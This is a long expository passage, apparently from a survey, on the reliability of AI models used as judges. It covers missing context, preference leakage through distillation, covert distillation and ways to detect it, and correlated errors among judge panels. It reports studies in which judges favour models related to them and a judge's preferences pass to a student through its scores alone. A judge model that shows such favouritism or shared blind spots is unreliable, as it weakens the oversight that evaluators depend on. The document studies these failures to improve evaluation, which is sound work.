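A judge in an empty session doesn't know what the candidate had to do. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built ContextualJudgeBench from 2,000 pairs of answers that a judge has to compare against a source document. In one pair, the question is who has the first pick in this year's basketball draft, and the document covers the 2015 draft. Both answers name the right team, but one adds a claim about 2018 that isn't in the document. A judge without the document couldn't tell that the claim was unsupported.

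The difficulty is even clearer with refusals, because a judge can't tell whether a refusal is correct without seeing the document. In 250 pairs, the document contained the answer, so the judge should have rejected a response that said the question couldn't be answered. In another 250, the document lacked the answer, so the refusal was correct.

Judges still made many mistakes when they had the document. A judge scored a point only if it picked the better answer in both orders, so guessing would earn 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It rejected 96.0% of the unjustified refusals but accepted only 48.4% of the justified ones. Accuracy generally fell as the documents got longer, so evaluators have a reason to leave out irrelevant material. But they have to know which passages matter, and Kumar and colleagues' tests showed that judges do worse without the source.

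Giving a judge a reference answer can also help. Guerra and colleagues found that judges gave known-correct answers one of the top two ratings 97.5% of the time when they were shown the correct answer and 73.3% of the time when they weren't. That gap exaggerates the benefit because the graded answer was identical to the reference, so the judge only had to match the two texts.

The original request looks less useful in Song's experiments. The subagent, which had the request, scored below the reviewer that had only the artifact. In the later study, withholding the request from reviewer models made by other companies changed F1 by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, but Song didn't test these differences for significance. The reviewers were also looking for planted mistakes, such as wrong facts and contradictions, many of which are visible without the request. A tutorial on the wrong subject would have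 passed if it had no such mistakes. A judge has to see the request to assess whether a candidate did what the user asked.

### What to keep and what to drop

An evaluator can decide whether to keep each piece of text by asking whether changing it could change the correct verdict. With different words on the publisher's list, a draft that now passes might fail, so the evaluator keeps the list. The evaluator removes the earlier grader's score because Q's draft would be just as good if that score had been 9 out of 10 instead of 4.

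| In the old session | In the judge's new session |
|---|---|
| The task, including changes the user made along the way | Keep, as one current statement |
| Source documents the candidate had to respect | Keep |
| Limits on length, vocabulary or tools | Keep |
| Grading criteria | Keep |
| The author's reasoning and replies to criticism | Drop, unless they are part of the work being graded |
| Earlier scores, other judges' votes, verdicts on other items | Drop |
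| What will happen after the verdict | Drop |

A reference answer or a test log can help the judge find out what is correct. The judge should see it if somebody other than the author has checked it and the question has one right answer.

The hard cases are those where the author's reasoning contains a real requirement. Suppose P's chat includes the remark that the draft avoids the word "pressure" because the class hasn't reached it yet. If the user said so, the requirement belongs in the task statement, preferably in the user's own words. If P only assumed it, it should be left out. P shouldn't write the new task statement, because its summary could reintroduce its argument. Back-translation needs a stricter rule, because the translating model must not see the original at all.

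### A trial large enough to measure the benefit

Evaluators can use fresh sessions without waiting for better evidence. Song estimates that a review session processes about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and a typical production session more than 50,000, so starting a new session may even be cheaper than continuing the old one. We don't yet know how much accuracy a fresh session adds, and 30 artifacts are too few to measure that.

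In Song's first run, the fresh session led a same-session review by 11.5 points, with a standardised effect of 0.52. Dividing one by the other shows that the difference varied from artifact to artifact with a standard deviation of about 22 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of artifacts needed is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (22/*δ*)²

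With 30 artifacts, *δ* is about 11 points, so a single run could reliably detect only a very large benefit. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 150 artifacts, and detecting the 1.5-point difference in the revised results would take about 1,700. Reviewing each artifact several times would reduce the number of artifacts needed, because some of the variation comes from the reviewer's inconsistency.

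The trial should use mistakes that models made themselves, in work that hidden tests or experts can check, and should include plenty of correct work to measure false alarms too. Several models would review every item in one language, with the same request and sources each time. One group of reviews would start fresh, and another would continue the original session. A third would follow an equally long conversation about something else, to show whether length alone makes reviews less accurate. Each further group would start fresh with only one thing added back, either the author's reasoning, an earlier score, another judge's vote or a note about consequences. Comparing the groups would measure the overall benefit of a fresh session and show which omissions produce it.

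## How a judge's preferences reach the graded model through training data

A fresh session clears the judge's prompt, but it can't change how the graded model learned to write. If that model was trained on the judge's answers, its writing may still have the judge's phrasing and layout, and may score higher for that reason. Li, Sun and colleagues named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and extended the study in 2026.

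Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Li and colleagues call the model that learns the *student* and the model that writes its training data the *generator*. Leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher, on average, than an equally capable unrelated judge would. They count three relations:

- the judge and the generator are the same model;
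- one inherits from the other, because a developer trained it further or trained a new model on its outputs;
- both belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured needs no such training link between judge and candidate.

### Measuring the leak

Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had three generators, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer all of them. They then trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each generator's answers. They used raw pre-trained versions of the students because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. The trained students answered 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair of generators, each generator judged its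 own student's answers against those of the other's student.

On AlpacaEval, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini did as follows:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge declared its own student the winner. The *preference leakage score* takes each student's win rate under its own teacher and asks how far it exceeds that student's average under the two judges, as a share of the average. Write *W*(*i*, *j*) for the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of generator *i*, and *A*(*i*) for the average of *W*(*i*, *i*) and *W*(*i*, *j*). Then

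score = ½ × {[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*)] / *A*(*i*) + [*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*)] / *A*(*j*)}

GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95%, so its 55.1% is 19.9% above that average. Gemini's student averaged 54.05%, so its 63.2% is 16.9% above its average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

When there are no ties and the students are about equally strong, the score is very close to the simple difference between the judges, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. The score therefore measures disagreement between two judges. It can't show which of them is biased, and it would be zero for two judges with the same preferences even if both overrated their own students relative to everyone else's.

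Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table averages the two question sets.

| Generators, also serving as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

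The pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage. Three annotators compared the students' answers on 100 questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. But Llama's low bias alone wouldn't bring the pair's score to zero if GPT-4o favoured its student, so the two judges probably had similar preferences. An evaluator who used one to check the other would have found no problem.

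The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. Smaller student models generally leaked more, perhaps because they learn a teacher model's format more easily than its substance. Evidence from a real leaderboard is limited. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena users did.

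### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues varied the relation between judge and generator, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of judge to generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
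| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance experiments, the first students generated the training data for a second generation. The final students were not trained directly on the judge's outputs, yet nearly all the leakage remained. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students trained on outputs from other models in their own series. These results suggest that indirect training on a judge's outputs matters more than sharing a developer with the judge.

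The 2.8% is only weakly reassuring, because a judge that decides nearly at random would also score close to zero. The judges from a different series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were both older and weaker.

The score depended heavily on the training method. The 23.6% comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers. The score fell to 5.2% with direct preference optimisation, where the generator only picked the better of two existing answers and the student learned from those choices. Putting four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%. Li and colleagues also mixed human-written text or other models' answers into the generator's data, which then made up 10% to 70% of the total. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it clearly disappeared.

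A judge can also influence a student through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge made to prefer one animal scored the lists, and the student trained on the scores. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student moved measurably towards its judge's animal, compared with an otherwise identical student whose judge preferred another animal. The shifts were small, and a typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They did find that a judge's preference for undesirable answers, such as rude ones, could carry over to the student's own answers. A model that learned from a judge's scores is therefore also a relative of that judge, though probably a more distant one than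 a model that learned from its prose.

### What the judge responds to

The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment didn't seem to recognize their own students' answers. When asked whether a single answer came from their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. Given two answers, they picked the right one 30% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Llama scored the 30%, which is so far below chance that it may have been telling the answers apart but picking the wrong one. A small classifier based on BERT, an older language model, did far better after training on the students' answers, naming the right student 82.4% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

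The trace is therefore in the text, and a judge may respond to it without being able to identify it. *Style over Substance* (2026) found something similar in descriptions of people's emotions. A simple word-frequency classifier identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time, and a predictor given only the names of the systems that wrote each pair picked the preferred description almost as well as a trained judge.

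Newer models are better at identifying a text's author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for most texts by several earlier Kimi and Qwen models. But it attributed nearly every text by two newer Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to Claude. A current judge might therefore mistake another company's answer for one from its own model family, and Chae and colleagues' experiment with labels suggests that such a belief can change a score. The 2026 paper tested only attribution, so it is not known whether Fable also overrates Kimi K3's answers.

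Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It was also higher when judges cited fairness as a reason for their verdict than when they cited completeness. This pattern fits a bias that works through the judge's taste, since style doesn't affect whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### Attempts to remove it

If the judge's preference comes from style, rewriting the answers should reduce it. Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B neutralise one kind of feature at a time before judging. They used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 had been discontinued.

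| Answers judged | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without the original style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Without the original format | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Without the original wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Style and format account for a good part of the leakage between GPT and Gemini, but much less between Llama and Gemini. Rewriting an answer can also change what the judge is supposed to grade, as it can in Mahbub and Feng's attempts to disguise authorship.

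A second test used answers that people had already compared. It measured *error bias*, which is how often the judge chose the target model's answer when people preferred the other model's, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. Zero means that the mistakes are balanced.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
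| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for every item | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar held-out items | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, which Li and colleagues call contextual calibration, made much difference, but it may not have been correcting leakage. According to the paper's appendix, each pair contained an answer by GPT-4, the target, and one by a GPT-4 student such as Vicuna. A positive error bias would then mean that the judge overrated GPT-4's own answers relative to the student's, which is self-preference. This may also explain why paraphrasing failed here but helped in the first test. Repeating the test with answers from GPT-4's students and an unrelated model's students would show whether calibration also corrects leakage.

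A project that trains its own model can keep the evaluating judge's preferences out of that training by reserving the judge for the final evaluation. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, training systems to rank children's stories by how well they fit a culture. One judge supplied the training scores. A second, from another model family, supplied only the final evaluation, and the researchers never used it to tune a setting or choose a version. This separation can't remove any preferences the two judges already shared.

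### When nobody discloses the ancestry

An evaluator given a finished model has to find out which other models were used to train it, and developers rarely publish that. Apartsin and Aperstein exclude any judge from the candidate's own vendor and describe this as a structural guarantee against same-family favouritism, but the guarantee holds only if a model's vendor reliably indicates which models it was trained from.

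Models from different companies often don't have independent training data. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's requests included grading answers against rubrics, so Claude supplied training scores as well as text. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, whose Qwen models researchers often use as unrelated judges. Some companies use another company's data openly and lawfully. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. If K2.5 had itself been trained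 on Claude's outputs, a Claude judge grading Inkling would be grading a model trained indirectly on Claude, even though the three models come from different companies.

These accusations don't show how much any model learned from Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for language model training. Li and colleagues gave each student model only a fifth as many, but those students had little else to learn from. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, which outside evaluators don't have. Even the owner of a suspected teacher model may be unsure at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg it was too early to say whether Moonshot had trained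 Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

An outsider can sometimes infer a teacher from the model itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier version of the same model. For each possible teacher, they collect some of its text and compute

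score = (earlier version's loss on the text) − (student's loss on the text)

where the loss is lower the better a model predicts the text. Suppose the student has a loss of 1.2 on teacher A's text and 1.0 on teacher B's, while the earlier version had 1.5 and 1.1. The student predicts B's text better, but it has improved more on A's (0.3 against 0.1), so A is the likelier teacher.

The method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained themselves. With ten candidates, it identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven publicly released models they tested. As few as 32 training examples left a detectable signal. But the method needs word-by-word probabilities from the student and its earlier version, and it assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training. Accuracy fell to zero when they hid the teacher's reasoning and kept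 only its final answers, which rules out many of the closed models that evaluators most often use as judges. It was also harder to decide whether a model had any of the candidate teachers than to pick the likeliest one. Accuracy on that task was 83% for unfamiliar students and 61% for unfamiliar teachers.

The owner of a teacher model has more ways to detect whether a student was trained on its output. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words so that a model trained on them shows a detectable pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for a watermarked teacher through ordinary access to the student, though rewriting the teacher's text before training weakens the evidence. Neither method helps an evaluator whose judge has no such mark. A negative result also doesn't rule out the judge's influence. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic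 Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) warns that the evidence can vanish when a small share of suspect data is mixed with other data, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe.

An evaluator should check the candidate's documentation for any model that supplied its training text or scores, and treat credible distillation reports as a reason to prefer another judge. If doubt remains, comparing scores across judges can help. If a Claude judge gives Kimi K3 a 62% win rate and three other judges average 54% on the same answers, the evaluator should report the result with and without the Claude judge, and have people check a sample of the answers on which it disagrees with the others. The eight-point gap might come from leakage, or Claude might be the better judge. A small gap wouldn't rule out leakage, because the other three judges may also have been trained on Claude's outputs.

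## Do judges from different model families make independent errors?

Judges from different model families make many of the same mistakes. In most studies, two judges from different families share only slightly fewer errors than two from the same family. Distillation between companies may be one cause.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of items. If they err independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. All three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%.

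Now suppose the judges all give the same verdict on 39% of items, with an 80% chance of being right, and vote independently on the rest. The panel is then less accurate than before, even though each judge's accuracy is unchanged.

| | Independent errors | One shared vote on 39% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| All three right | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 8.3% |
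| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 11.7% |

The majority verdict's accuracy falls by less than four points, which an evaluator might not notice, but unanimous verdicts become much less reliable. The panel is now unanimous on 71% of items instead of 52%, and its unanimous verdicts are wrong nearly eight times as often. An evaluator who sends only split verdicts to a person will never catch these errors.

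Researchers usually summarise the overlap as a correlation. For each judge, they write 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, then correlate two judges' lists. The result is 0 if the judges' errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they get exactly the same items wrong. In the example it is 0.39.

The effective number of judges follows from this correlation. If *k* judges' errors each have variance *v* and an average correlation of *ρ*, the average of their errors has variance (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]. For *n* independent judges the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

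effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Three judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.39 are equivalent to 3/1.78, or about 1.7, independent judges. Thirty such judges are equivalent to about 2.4, and adding more can never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

The formula describes how much an average of votes fluctuates, so it can miss changes that affect the outcome of a majority vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with the result of a verification check. The panel became more accurate, but its effective number did not detectably change. All the gains came from votes that had split four to three, where accuracy rose by more than ten points.

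### Models that pick the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared mistakes looked at models answering questions, not judging. Kim and colleagues used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine, it was 42%, compared with 13%. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

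Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In the regression, agreement also rose by 13.5 points on Helm and 5.0 on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, two strong models from different companies are therefore likely to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company. This may be partly because strong models mostly fail on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

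They then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Such a judge can misgrade models without favouring any of them. It passes a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated weaker models, especially those related to it. It underrated stronger models because it failed their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with judges that graded free-text answers. They measured how similar two models were with a score built like Cohen's kappa.

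Observed agreement here is the probability that the two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if their wrong picks were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

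Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

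Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models, pairing each only with models from other developers, and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But their measure assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the options, so it counts models choosing the same tempting wrong option as similarity, as Kim and colleagues' measure does.

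### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli directly measured shared mistakes among nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the items came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each part and used the majority human label as the gold label. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is fixed in advance.

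Kohli estimated how well independent judges would do by simulating their votes. Each simulated judge confused one label with another at the same rate as the real judge. Kohli calculated these rates separately for items on which people agreed more and items on which they agreed less.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
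| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, while the simulation predicted fewer than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

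Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families. Only two of the 36 pairs shared a family, and their error correlations were 0.437 (OpenAI) and 0.435 (Meta), compared with an average of 0.389 for the other 34. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the resulting seven had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the 2.09 of an average set of seven, probably because the best judges failed on the same hard items. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger, at 0.109, but it also rests on only two same-family pairs.

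Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94, meaning they shared more of their mistakes, and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Better ways to combine the votes

If a simple majority vote wastes information, a better rule might recover it, and Kohli tried three. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without gold labels. The second gives more weight to judges that were more accurate on labelled items. The third chooses weights that minimise the judges' shared error, as an investor spreads money across shares that don't fall together.

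The two stable rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. Dawid–Skene achieved this on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Weighting by shared error closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

Kohli slightly overstates the case in concluding that no weighting can overcome the correlation. Giving all the weight to the best single judge is one possible weighting, and by the figures in the table it closes 33% to 46% of the gap on every test except MNLI. So some of the shortfall comes from weaker judges outvoting a better one. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 points.

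Kohli acknowledges that nobody can identify the best judge without gold labels. An evaluator who has none should compare the panel with a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and their majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate. Verga and colleagues' panel offered the same benefit, which correlated errors reduce but do not eliminate.

### Could the gold labels be at fault?

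A wrong gold label makes good judges look as if they share a mistake. Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, but the gold labels are wrong on 10% of items chosen at random. On those items, every judge that gives the right verdict is marked wrong. With two possible verdicts, the apparent correlation between the judges' errors is 0.17, and the effective number of judges falls from 9 to 3.8. Labels from people who disagree with each other could have the same effect. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges missed, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most.

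Kohli's main reply is that the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, although the gold labels are much more reliable there. The effective number was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a crowd's vote. The direction of the mistakes is also evidence against random labelling errors. In 26 of the 51 cases, the judges said "contradiction" when people had mostly chosen something else, although contradiction was the gold label for only 16.5% of items.

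Comparing the judges with people helps to separate the causes. Kohli drew ten of the 100 people's labels at random for each item, treated the draws as ten judges, and calculated their effective number. It was 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws are independent by construction, so the fall from ten must come from the items, some of which are harder or more ambiguous than others. The effective number for the language model judges was much lower, between 2.2 and 2.5. Ambiguous items therefore explain a good deal of the overlap, especially on AlphaNLI, but not all of it.

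*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares the spread of labels from 32 models with the spread of people's labels, rather than with a single gold label, on the same three parts of ChaosNLI. It estimates that 2.3 randomly chosen people would match the human spread as closely as the models do on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Measured against a single gold label, the same panels had effective numbers of only 2.0 to 2.2. The single label therefore understates a panel's value, but if 32 judges are worth only about two to four people, their labels are still mostly redundant.

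Planting errors in true claims removes most of the doubt about labels, because the researcher knows which claims are false. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in 600 true claims and asked three small judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whether each altered claim was correct. The judges' failures to notice the change correlated at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Among the changes GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of the wrong numbers and 3.1% of the wrong names. These rates are 3 and 18 times what independent errors would produce, though changes that are hard for any reader to notice would account for some of the excess.

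When the same three judges received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted one of these detectable errors. This test was easy because the reference directly contradicted the altered detail. On 190 false scientific claims, unanimous acceptances fell from 10 to 0 when the judges could read the published abstract, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.11. Without references, a panel of larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 claims, so using larger judges did not help, and access to a reference mattered more than which models were on the panel.

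### Other tasks and newer models

All four of Kohli's tests ask for a choice among two or three labels. Judges that score essays or review code might share fewer errors, but the evidence is thin. *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 judges rate answers on several qualities and found an average correlation of 0.49 between judges on two collections that people had labelled. On a third, whose reference labels came from GPT-4, it was 0.71. These correlations would limit a panel to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges, respectively. However, they seem to be correlations between the judges' ratings rather than their errors, and the ratings of two excellent judges would correlate highly even if they had no mistakes in common.

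Forecasting raises a similar problem, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no particular belief. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. But a forecast's error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, and what happened is the same for every forecaster. Three cautious forecasters who always said something close to 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors.

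Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have replaced most of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested newer models on questions with known answers. It drew on a pool of 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Among the 15 models in its leading group, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a hard one. By the formula, those 15 models are equivalent to 2.0 independent models on the mixed set and 2.4 on the hard one, almost the same as the result for Kohli's nine judges.

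The study also found that pairwise correlations understate how often the models are all wrong on the same question. This happened with all 15 models on 3.3% of the mixed questions and 3.0% of the hard ones, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained with only one model per company. However, it rests on 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other, and a few errors in the answer key could account for much of it. Even so, newer models show no sign of making independent errors, and neither did the 2025 models.

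### What a second family adds

Kohli's comparison within families uses only two pairs of judges, so it needs support from larger samples. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations, or 210 pairs. Correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of the pairs within families may be one model with two different prompts, which would exaggerate the difference. The whole panel had an effective number of about 2.6 independent judges. It was more accurate than any single judge, while Kohli's panels were not on three of four tests. Adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

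In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) made the broadest comparison, with 15 open-weight models from five families judging the same true and false claims. For the family comparison they used *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true. Errors were more correlated within families than across them, at 0.36 versus 0.26 with one kind of probe and 0.42 versus 0.35 with another.

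The next table converts these correlations into the effective number of a three-judge panel.

| Source of the correlations | Three judges from one family | Three judges from three families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| *SynthAVE* | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 1.63 | 1.76 |

By this measure, replacing a single-family panel with judges from three families adds between 0.1 and 0.3 of an independent judge.

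The practical benefit can be smaller still, because what matters to an evaluator is how often the judges accept the same wrong answer. If two judges wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

of them. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. With a judge from another family and a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. But if the new judge is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is back up to 9.5%. A better judge from the original family, one that accepts only 15%, would bring it down to 8.1%, slightly better than the change of family.

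Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted a false claim about as often as two models from different families. The rates were 9.8% for the same family and 8.9% for different families with the first probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether its models came from different families.

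A similar trade-off applies to favouritism. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) analyses leaderboards on which a panel of judges scores the models. Adding judges can't reduce the inflation in the winner's score below a minimum, which depends on how large the judges' biases are and how much the judges share them. Judges from a second model family lower this minimum only if they are less like the other judges and not much more biased.

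#### When a second family made no difference

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found two model families whose errors overlapped more than those of two models from the same family. Each judge read the same evidence on 300 claims and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. To measure overlap, the researchers compared how often two judges were both right or both wrong with the rate their accuracies alone would predict. The measure is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

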